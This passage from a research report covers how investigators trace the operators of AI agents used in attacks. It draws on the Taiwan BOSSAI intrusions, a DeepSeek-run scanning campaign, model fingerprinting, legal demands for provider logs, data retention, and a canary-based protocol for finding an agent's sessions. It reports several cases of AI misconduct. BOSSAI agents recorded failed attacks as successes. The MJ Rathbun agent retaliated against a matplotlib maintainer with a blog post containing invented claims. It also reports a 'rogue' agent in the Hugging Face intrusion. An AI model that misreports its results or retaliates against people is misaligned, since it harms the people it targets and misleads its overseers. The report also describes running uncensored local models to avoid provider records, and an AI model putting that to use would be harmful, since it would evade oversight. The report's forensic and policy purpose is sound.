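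The agents collected data or gained access at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The data included times, incident types and street-level locations from emergency calls in seven Taipei districts.

Providers would have had no log of the attacks that ran on local models, but they may have logged the building work and the refused requests. Those logs could identify an account if investigators knew which providers to ask.

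Acronis had a better source, the attacker's own server, which at first looked like a badly configured development system. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the attacker's command history, stolen credentials and victims' data. From this evidence, Acronis concluded with high confidence that the attacker was one person in the city of Hualien.

In September 2026, an unregistered funeral operator quarreled with a bereaved family in Taoyuan. Officers who responded searched him, found an illegal drug cartridge and arrested him, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026). Investigators then asked how he had been learning of deaths so quickly. They compared abnormal connections to the emergency systems with network traces and other digital evidence, and identified three men with technical backgrounds, according to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意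 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026).

Taiwan's Investigation Bureau alleges that the three men ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad and sold the emergency data to funeral businesses (張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*). The companies that rented out those servers should have had billing records, but the police and the bureau don't cite any or mention a model provider. The buyer of the stolen data gave investigators a route to the alleged hackers that didn't depend on how they ran their models.

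Acronis found one attacker, but the authorities suspect three people. Both could be right if one man ran the server and the others found customers or supplied tools. A command history, like the conversation logs in the Mexican case, is weak evidence that somebody worked alone. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* points out that the authorities have not established what each suspect did, and that Acronis's evidence doesn't prove that all three took part in the attacks abroad.

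The victims don't quite match either. The authorities say the men broke into systems belonging to the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department. Acronis found that the agents had tried to guess logins for the national agency's portal, but it did not confirm that they got in. The authorities date the attacks from April, and Acronis observed the system for only 12 days, so an earlier break-in could explain the difference. The courts have ordered two of the three men detained and the third is on bail, but none has been convicted.

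Unit 42 and Acronis could describe their attackers in detail because they had the attackers' files. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operators. When an operator runs the model privately and doesn't expose the machine, researchers may never learn that an attack used an open-weight model.

### How capable these models are

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are some months behind the best hosted ones. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code took place more than a year earlier, in September 2025, so the best open-weight models can probably now do much of what Claude did in that campaign. A group with enough hardware could attempt something similar without leaving any record at a model provider.

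Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to analyse a large amount of data from the July intrusion, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Understanding an attack is easier than carrying one out, but the two tasks need much of the same knowledge.

Zhipu's next version, GLM-5.3, is also available without its refusals. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the start-up Abliteration released a modified version and promotes it for jobs such as offensive hacking. The start-up says the model keeps its original reasoning, programming and agent skills. If the seller's claim is true, an operator can use a model that won't refuse without giving up those skills.

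The operators in the two documented cases got much less from their models. BOSSAI's local models had too little computing power and made frequent mistakes. Radar Digital reports that some agents recorded failed attacks as successes. They still stole emergency records, partly because some targets were poorly protected. One supplier of dispatch technology had left a default password on its database.

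DeepSeek's model chose its own targets in the campaign that Unit 42 describes. It found 25,209 possible targets in China, sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and identified three running vulnerable versions. It failed to break into any of the three because they lacked a setting the attack needed. The hacker did the confirmed damage by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly and that targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

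Hardware requirements make it harder for an operator to avoid leaving records. The largest open-weight models need several expensive processors, which most individuals would have to rent, creating a billing record. Smaller models fit on a home computer but make more mistakes. The exposed servers that SentinelLABS found mostly ran small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files were heavily compressed to save memory. An agent using one of these servers could write many spam or phishing messages, but it would be less suited to a long intrusion. A state agency or a rich criminal group can buy its own processors, so the operators best able to avoid provider records may also be among the most dangerous.

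### Recognising a model from its output

If an agent leaves behind messages, notes or code, an investigator may be able to work out which model wrote them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. The differences persisted after another model had rewritten or translated the text.

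An investigator who can talk to the agent can also try to identify its model from its replies. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025), in *LLMmap*, sent chosen questions to applications and compared the replies with those of known models. They could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using as few as eight questions. This method might work on an agent that answers email, but not if the only trace of the agent is a server log.

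Accuracy in a real case would probably be lower. A classifier trained on five models has to choose one of them, even if a sixth wrote the text. Commands in a server log also have a less recognisable style than full answers, and many are copied from the same public tools. A model trained on Claude's outputs may write somewhat like Claude, which matters because several Chinese companies have allegedly used Claude for training.

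Recognising a model can still save an investigator time. If an agent's messages match Claude's writing style, the investigator can ask Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell Claude to search their logs. This could help even when the operator is wrong about which model the agent runs on, as with the Kimi customers whose requests Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude. If the messages match GLM-5.3's style, the agent could have used Zhipu's own service, another company that hosts the model, or a private copy. The investigator can't determine which from the style alone, so they may ask every host and find that no provider has a record.

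A match also cannot distinguish one operator from another. Everyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the same parameters, so two operators who give their agents similar instructions will get similar writing. A message might still reveal something the operator supplied, such as a name, a private grievance or a server address.

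## Getting provider records by legal demand, at home and across borders

An agent that runs on a hosted model leaves records with the provider, but outsiders can see them only if the provider volunteers them or is legally compelled to hand them over. The first known US federal warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in October 2025, after a court in Maine unsealed it and *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported on it. The suspect wasn't running an agent, but investigators tracing an agent would use the same kind of demand.

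### The first known ChatGPT warrant

Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify someone who helped run at least 15 dark-web forums whose content included child sexual abuse material. According to heise's *Precedent*, the suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. In one prompt, the suspect asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, and another had produced a Trump-style poem about the song "Y.M.C.A."

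Investigators used these exchanges to get a warrant for the account behind them. The warrant covered the user's other conversations, names and addresses linked to the account, and payment data. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers it properly limited because it applied only to the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific answers. OpenAI replied with an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

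The spreadsheet at most confirmed who the suspect was. According to heise, investigators didn't need it, because the suspect had also told the undercover agent about his medical examinations, his seven years living in Germany and his father's service in Afghanistan. These details led them to a man who had worked at Ramstein Air Force Base, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. If OpenAI's records contained his name or bank card, they would strongly support the identification, since a stranger's account is very unlikely to contain the same poem.

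An investigator tracing an agent might have similar evidence. If an agent sends someone a long threatening email, the provider whose model wrote it could search its stored text for the message and would probably find one account. A search for a common network command could match thousands of accounts, most of them belonging to people who did nothing wrong. Pfefferkorn calls a warrant for everyone who entered a given text a "reverse prompt warrant", and compares it to asking Google for everyone who searched for a street address. Those searchers could include an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

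OpenAI requires government requests to identify accounts "unambiguously", which seems to rule out such searches, though the Maine warrant also started from text. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) raises the concern that compliance would encourage more requests. After Google began answering warrants for everyone near a place at a given time, those warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. A model provider could do the same with prompts, but investigators would lose narrow searches as well as broad ones.

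In a later case, the FBI used a warrant to get prompts given to Grok, xAI's model, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. A man had allegedly used the prompts to make more than 200 nonconsensual sexual videos of a woman he knew. The FBI already knew who he was, so it could specify the account. In a Florida murder case, prosecutors quoted questions that the accused man had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body, according to ABC 17 News. Such prompts can be strong evidence of intent once investigators have a suspect.

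### How often governments ask

In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), Diggs, a former US attorney, predicted "a lot more warrants" like the one in Maine. The figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and the two companies' earlier reports support that prediction.

| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Requests that produced data |
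|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 54 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 209 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Non-content requests to OpenAI rose almost elevenfold in a year and a half. These requests cover records such as names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history, so they are the most likely to yield a payer's name. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of them and 83% of requests for content. The companies don't say how many requests concerned agents, and most may well have concerned ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The table also leaves out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges.

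Anthropic receives requests about far fewer accounts than it bans. The content and non-content requests it received in the second half of 2025 covered at most 63 accounts, while Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans of all kinds in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sometimes gives information to the authorities without waiting for a demand, but police have probably never asked about the great majority of accounts it has banned.

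### What each US demand can reach

The main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. One of its provisions, 18 U.S.C. § 2703, sets different requirements for different records.

| Demand | Who has to approve it | What it can reach | What it adds to tracing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge in advance | Name, address, session times, assigned network addresses, type of service, "means and source of payment" | The account holder and payer |
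| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge, given specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material | Other records without content, probably including which key and model each request used | A match between a victim's log and a session |
| Search warrant | A judge, given probable cause | Prompts and answers as well | What somebody told the agent to do |

The payment details include any card or bank account number. An investigator who has extracted an API key from malware can therefore subpoena the provider for the account and card details, then the bank for the cardholder's identity, without reading any prompts. Other companies hold similar records. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* lists the source of payment and the addresses used to log in among the basic details that governments request about its customers.

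If a thief used the key, these subpoenas lead to the victim of the theft. The login addresses may raise suspicion, but investigators often need the text to see that the requests had nothing to do with the account holder's business. A subpoena is the easiest demand to make and quickly provides a name, but an investigator may need a warrant to find out that the named person didn't make the requests.

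Congress wrote the Act with telephone and early computer services in mind, so lawyers have had to work out whether it covers AI companies. Pfefferkorn argues that it does. For over 20 years, US courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no person answers at the other end. The Maine warrant also cited the Act, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the investigator who applied for it may have copied standard wording. When an AI agent calls a model, software may write the prompts as well as the answers, but the argument probably still holds because the text is still a communication between the account holder's machine and the provider's.

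As written, the Act lets investigators get some stored content without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), however, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails stored by a provider. Large technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for content since then. OpenAI (2025) discloses content to US authorities only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer, requiring "appropriate legal process" such as a subpoena, court order or warrant.

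OpenAI notifies the user before it discloses data, unless the law prohibits this or circumstances are exceptional, such as when an account is compromised. This lets innocent users challenge a bad request. It could also give an operator time to wipe the machine that holds the agent's transcripts, so investigators may ask a judge to forbid the notice.

### When the victim sues

A private victim can't get a search warrant. The shop whose server an agent flooded could instead sue an unnamed defendant, as Microsoft did over the stolen Azure keys. In US federal court, a plaintiff normally has to wait before demanding evidence, but the judge can allow early subpoenas to identify the defendant. To sue under the federal hacking law, the shop would generally need to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

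The shop has the times and source addresses of the flood, but these may not be enough for a model provider to identify the account. OpenAI (2026) warns private litigants that it may be unable to identify an account from a name, network address, physical address or phone number alone, and suggests providing an email address. The shop should therefore start with the cloud host that owns the source address. If the host supplies its customer's email address, the shop can ask OpenAI whether that email address has an account. OpenAI accepts subpoenas from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for Northern California, and out-of-state demands that a California court has adopted.

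The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give subscriber and payment records to a private party, but it generally forbids disclosing the content of communications, even in response to a civil subpoena. If AI companies fall under the Act, the shop could learn who paid for an account without seeing the instructions that the operator gave the agent. The account holder can consent to disclosure of that content, and is more likely to do so if they are another victim than if they ordered the attack.

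Private litigants have obtained prompts from OpenAI in at least one dispute. In November 2025 a judge ordered it to give newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs for their copyright lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). But OpenAI was the defendant in that case, and the logs were anonymized, so they can't identify an operator. OpenAI might count as the recipient of its users' prompts, and the Act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure. If courts accepted that reading, a provider could choose to show the shop the relevant text.

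### How long providers keep the text

Investigators can stop a provider from deleting records while they prepare a demand. A request under section 2703(f) doesn't need a judge's approval and requires the provider to keep the records it has for 90 days. Investigators can renew it for another 90. The provider doesn't have to disclose anything yet or start recording anything new. Anthropic received seven of these requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

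Private victims have no equivalent power. They can ask a provider to keep a log, but a company outside the lawsuit usually has no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena or court order. The states that demanded preservation after the Hugging Face intrusion wrote to OpenAI as the operator under investigation, so OpenAI had its own legal reasons to comply.

At the main providers, text sent through the API is usually deleted within a month, and an investigator can't count on having that long. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days, unless the law or a need to prevent harm requires longer. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* gives the same limit for prompts that Google logs to check for violations, and Azure's limit is also 30 days. Anthropic promises deletion within 30 days in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, while its *API and data retention* lists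 conversation content as not retained by default for most models.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for longer, up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven. This helps most when the provider noticed the harm. In a case like the 2025 espionage campaign, where each request looked legitimate, the provider could delete early requests before anyone recognised the pattern.

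How long records last also depends on the product. OpenAI keeps conversations stored through its Conversations API until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations review their staff's use of Claude. When Claude Code runs on an employee's own machine, the transcripts available through this API are kept for six years unless the organisation sets a different period. If a company's agent caused damage last year, investigators might still find a transcript there long after an ordinary API log would have been deleted.

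These limits mostly apply to text. OpenAI separates customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information. Companies generally have to keep payment records for years for tax and accounting. An investigator who requests records late may therefore learn who paid for an account and that it spent $900 on the day of an attack, but not what the agent was doing.

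Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no text. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these contracts only to customers they approve, so a criminal with a new account probably wouldn't have one. But if a thief steals a key from a bank that has one, the provider may not keep the thief's text either. Both companies still keep some data under these contracts, such as images that may show child abuse at OpenAI and flagged sessions at Anthropic.

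Anthropic restricted zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. When customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon keeps the text, so a warrant addressed to Anthropic could go to the wrong company.

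Banks and other regulated businesses objected to the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers to let eligible customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and receive the alerts themselves. Anthropic also promised them zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. Storing the data with the customer protects confidential information, and a bank can use the alerts to spot a stolen key. But if the customer is the operator under investigation, it controls the best evidence. Investigators would have to search the customer's systems or send a demand to the cloud company, and the text may be unreadable without the customer's encryption key.

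OpenAI kept zero data retention for its frontier models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which automated checks look for patterns across requests, and staff see only the category and severity of an alert. An investigator could learn from the alert that an account had probably been used for hacking, but not which victim the agent attacked.

Unrelated litigation can also preserve evidence. Until 26 September 2025, a court order in the newspapers' lawsuit required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reports that the Times still wanted it to keep a specific set of data from April to September 2025. Some text that OpenAI would ordinarily have deleted may therefore survive, though police or other litigants may not be able to get it.

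Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. It does not generally require the logs to record who used the system, although people sometimes read it that way. Only for certain biometric systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database, must the logs identify people, and those are the people who verify the matches. Other articles require companies to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk just because its operator uses it to break into a network.

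### Records in another country

The slowest common route to foreign records is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its legal powers. A Brazilian investigator who wants prompts from OpenAI would send a request through Brazil's central authority to the US Department of Justice. American prosecutors would then ask a US judge for a warrant, and the records would come back the same way. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took an average of about ten months. That figure is old, but the procedure still has many steps.

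A foreign investigator may get the payer's name in weeks but wait most of a year for the prompts, because US law doesn't stop a provider from voluntarily giving a foreign government records without content, such as subscriber details. OpenAI may also respond directly to a foreign demand that would bind a local company.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route by letting authorities in countries that have an agreement with the United States send orders for content directly to American providers. The first two agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in October 2022 and January 2024. An order must concern serious crime and name a specific person, account or other identifier, and it cannot target Americans or people in the United States. An API key found in malware might count as an identifier. British police who had only the log of a server flooded with traffic would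 first have to find an account, and they might not know whether the account's operator was American.

The CLOUD Act also requires American providers to answer US warrants for data they control abroad. An OpenAI customer can't put prompts out of a US court's reach just by choosing to store them in Japan.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider's representative in another to produce records within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. They can also order the provider to preserve records for 60 days, extendable by 30. A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber data, which explicitly includes billing and payment data. For content, a judge must approve the order and the offence must be sufficiently serious, which attacks on computer systems generally are.

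It is less clear whether the regulation covers model providers. It applies to communications services, and to online services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that keeps a user's conversations for years arguably meets that test. The case is much weaker for an API that returns an answer and deletes the text a month later, and weaker still for one with a zero-retention contract. A provider that also stores customers' files could be covered for that service but not for others.

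Even if the regulation covers a provider, investigators normally have to send the order to whoever controls the data, which for prompts is often the business customer that sent them. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its API, meaning it handles the text on the customer's behalf. Investigators can go straight to the processor if they can't identify the controller or if contacting the controller might harm the investigation. Both exceptions would often apply when an agent's operator is unknown.

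OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Its policy, which took effect in January 2026, generally requires non-Irish authorities to obtain an Irish order through government channels. If the regulation covers the service, a German court could bypass those channels. A US company might still object that American law forbids it from disclosing content to a foreign government, and the regulation has a procedure for resolving such conflicts.

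By contrast, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. The Chinese authorities could approve a request made under a mutual assistance agreement, such as the one China has with the United States, but they would have little reason to help if they had sponsored the attack. An American court could still order a Chinese provider with US operations to produce the records, and the provider would then have to break either American or Chinese law.

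Article 36 matters when an agent runs on DeepSeek's own service, as in the campaign Unit 42 described. It matters less if a Chinese company has secretly forwarded the requests to Claude, because Anthropic would have a copy of the session in the United States. Investigators with a US warrant could get the text, and perhaps the forwarding company's identity, but the customer's name would probably still be in China.

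### A log that expires before the request arrives

Suppose an agent attacks a company in Brazil using a model from an American provider that deletes each prompt after 30 days. The company notices the attack two weeks later, and police need another 12 days to work out which provider to ask.

| Day | Event | Text the provider still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The agent works inside the company's network | All of it |
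| 24 | The company discovers the attack | All of it |
| 31 | Deletion begins | Days 2–10 |
| 36 | The provider receives a valid preservation request | Days 7–10 |
| 50 | Brazil sends a request for mutual legal assistance | Days 7–10 |
| 126 | The first preservation period ends, and investigators renew it | Days 7–10 |
| 216 | The second period ends | None |
| 350 | The warrant reaches the provider, ten months after Brazil's request | None |

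The provider deletes the records from the beginning of the attack first. These may be the most useful, because an operator is more likely to type instructions or test the agent at the start. If the operator's own network address appears only in those first sessions, the remaining text from days 7 to 10 might reveal very little about who ordered the attack, even if it shows a great deal about the attack itself.

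Preserving the log on day 25 would have saved all ten days of text, but the 180-day preservation period would have ended on day 205, long before a ten-month request could be completed. Brazil would need either the provider to keep the text longer voluntarily or the American authorities to work faster. If US police were investigating the same attack, they could serve a warrant on day 80 and get the text from days 7 to 10.

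If the victim were in Germany and the e-Evidence Regulation covered the provider, a court order issued on day 36 could produce the same four days of text by about day 46. Under a zero-retention contract, neither country could get any text from the provider unless an exception applied. In all cases, the subscriber and payment records would probably still exist on day 350.

### What an authentic record proves in court

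Once investigators have a provider's log, a US court will often admit it as a business record. Hearsay rules generally exclude statements made outside court, with an exception for records that a business keeps as part of its regular activity. An employee can certify that the company kept the log this way, often without appearing as a witness. The other side can still argue that the log's source or the method used to make it is untrustworthy.

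A certificate from OpenAI or Microsoft would usually be easy to get. A reseller that has closed its website and disappeared can't provide one, and a certificate from a reseller that invented token counts shouldn't be believed. OpenAI would face harder questions about transcripts that its own agents altered during the Hugging Face attack. A court might admit those transcripts but give them less weight.

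A reliable company's records can still be wrong. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on the basis of apparent shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to have serious faults. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the accused could rarely get that evidence. A person accused on the basis of a provider's log should be able to examine how the provider produced it, including whether other customers' requests could appear under the same account.

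Authenticating the log doesn't prove who used the account. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors had Facebook messages and a certificate from the company. A federal appeals court ruled that the certificate could show at most that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, and that prosecutors needed other evidence that Browne had written them. They had plenty, since Browne had admitted that the account was his and some recipients had met him in person.

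Prosecutors had much less evidence in *United States v. Vayner* (2014). They relied on a page from a Russian social network with the defendant's name, photograph and some details of his life. Another appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not sufficiently shown that he had created or controlled the page. The same objection would apply to an API account registered in someone's name, since someone else could have entered that name.

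The amount of proof needed depends on what the record is for. An American judge can admit a message as the defendant's if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the defendant wrote it. To win, a civil plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't turn these standards into exact percentages, but in the earlier example of a stolen key, matches on the holder's address and software left about an 8% chance that a thief had sent the requests. A plaintiff might win with that evidence, but a prosecutor would want more, such as a Telegram message in which the account holder gave the agent the order.

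## An agent with an unnamed operator, and a protocol for tracing such agents

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. A court can order a provider to hand over a log, but Shambaugh didn't know which provider had one. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously.

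Willison (2026) recounts that the agent used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun to propose a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information, and wrote a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. In his first account, copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact.

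### What Shambaugh could see

The agent's activity on GitHub was public, so anyone could download a list of what its account had done and when. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh found that the account had been active for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, since a person would have had to sleep, but it does little to show who decided on the attack, because an agent ordered to retaliate would also have worked through the night.

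Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone. But the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were active. The agent's own statements were no more useful. It wrote in one comment that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight.

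Shambaugh couldn't see which model the agent used, who provided it, whose account paid for it or what the operator had told it to do. He wrote that such agents allow harassment with "zero traceability". That fairly describes what one person could find out in a few days, but someone with a subpoena could have sought more evidence. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, and probably had an email address and login records for whoever created them. The operator also had a virtual server, so a hosting company probably had customer records. In his follow-up posts, Shambaugh mentions asking GitHub to keep the account as a public record, but doesn't describe any attempt to get its owner's details.

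### The operator's account

Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they liked. He asked them to prove the agent was theirs by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test doesn't require a provider's help, but it shows only that someone has access to the account, not who they are or whether they had access on the day of the attack.

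Somebody came forward in a statement on the agent's blog. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, in a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator said they had mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They didn't explain why they left the agent running for another six days.

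The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when right, but no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file. In a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of the lines.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without an order, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person was responsible. He points out that the agent researched and published posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. He also noticed that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight ones. This suggests the operator didn't write the posts the same way as the statement, but an operator can order an attack without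 writing it.

However, the operator was anonymous, had a reason to play down their part and could have made up the personality file. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that the evidence suggested somebody had directed the agent to produce hyperbolic posts, which would make a careless individual responsible. Even if Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, the operator ran the agent with very little supervision and kept it running after the attack.

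A provider's stored text could have helped settle the question. If the operator ordered the attack, the order would probably appear in the requests sent shortly before the post. The personality file also contained an instruction for the agent to reread its files every session, so the stored text would probably include successive versions of that file and show roughly when each line appeared.

The best copy of this evidence is probably gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. OpenClaw would normally have kept transcripts there, like the ones Gruber and Hilgert recovered in their tests. The AI Incident Database lists both the agent's deployer and its language model as unknown.

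### Whether using several providers mattered

The operator said they had switched between models from several providers, so no one company knew everything the agent was doing. This would have made it harder to reconstruct what happened, but not necessarily harder to identify the operator. If the operator had an account with each provider, any one of them might have had a real name or a bank card on file.

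To find out who wrote "Don't stand down", however, an investigator might need the log of whichever provider's model was running that day. The gaps in the logs might be smaller than the operator intended, because a provider that took over partway through a session would probably have received the conversation so far.

Switching providers also gives an investigator more companies to ask. In this case, each company could have searched its stored outputs from just before publication for a sentence from the 1,100-word post, but an agent that floods a server may leave no such text.

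### How a canary search works

When users report a problem to OpenAI, they can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the right log, as Ezell and colleagues point out. The victim of somebody else's agent has no such ID. The protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose creates a substitute by giving the agent something distinctive to read. It has five steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority works out what the agent reads and how to reach it.
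2. The authority draws up a list of possible canaries, picks some at random, keeps its choice secret and places them where the agent will read them.
3. It records when the agent read them, and adds a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
4. It sends the chosen canaries and the time window to each participating provider.
5. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that contain enough of the canaries. It can then warn or suspend the account holders, or give the authority the matches for further investigation.

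The authority doesn't see unrelated sessions, because the provider does the searching. Ordinary customers don't have to register their agents or identify themselves to every website.

Placing the canary is easy if the agent answers messages. MJ Rathbun replied to comments on GitHub, so a comment could have carried one. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next. The authority might put a marked file on a server the agent seems likely to visit, and set the file to send an alert when something opens it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, so the search misses the agent but doesn't implicate anyone else.

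Chocron and colleagues use two kinds of canary. An exact-text canary, which they call lexical, is a distinctive string such as a made-up reference number in a support message. The provider finds it with an ordinary text search. This works if the agent passes the text on unchanged, but speech recognition can transcribe a code incorrectly, and a summary may leave it out.

A semantic canary is a property of the content's meaning, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a message or the purpose of a web page. It can survive rewording, but the provider needs a trained classifier to detect it. Many people are angry on the phone, so one such property isn't enough to identify anyone. The authority therefore plants several such properties and looks for the combination.

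If $K$ is the set of $k$ canaries that the authority planted, and $F$ is the set of properties that the provider detects in a session, the session matches when

$$|F \cap K| \ge m$$

With $k = 5$ and $m = 4$, for example, a session matches if it contains at least four of the five canaries, so the classifier can miss one and still find the agent. Requiring all five would produce fewer false matches but miss more of the sessions in which the agent had read the canaries.

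### Three experiments

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and an agent that solves security challenges. They had a small language model generate 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each, then rewrite some of the user's messages to include writing patterns from a list of 30. They used about 180,000 unmarked conversations for comparison.

For the web test, the researchers marked pages from a sample of 10,000 real ones and compared them with roughly 200,000 others. The canaries were properties such as looking like a local business's site or a hobby site. In the security test, an agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites, each containing a hidden code that proved the agent had succeeded. They compared sessions on marked versions of these sites with 150 unmarked sessions.

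Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when they reached the model. The searches recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier in the security agent's input. In the web test, some canaries were lost before reaching the model. The published results show eight of the 30 canaries, and each of those still got through more than 60% of the time when another language model extracted the page's content first. Canaries in filenames and visible text tended to survive better than ones hidden in a page's code.

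The results for meaning-based canaries depended heavily on how many the researchers planted and how many they required for a match.

| Material | Canaries required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
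| Security challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Security challenges | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The detection rates may be too optimistic. In the web and security tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, so the classifier had more text in which to find the planted properties. In the security test, the researchers discarded any marked page on which the classifier found none of these properties, and they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results. The 96.4% detection rate in that test comes from only 28 marked sessions, and one false match among the 150 unmarked sessions changes the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. In the conversation test, the same model wrote the conversations and inserted the canaries, and real people's messages would be more varied.

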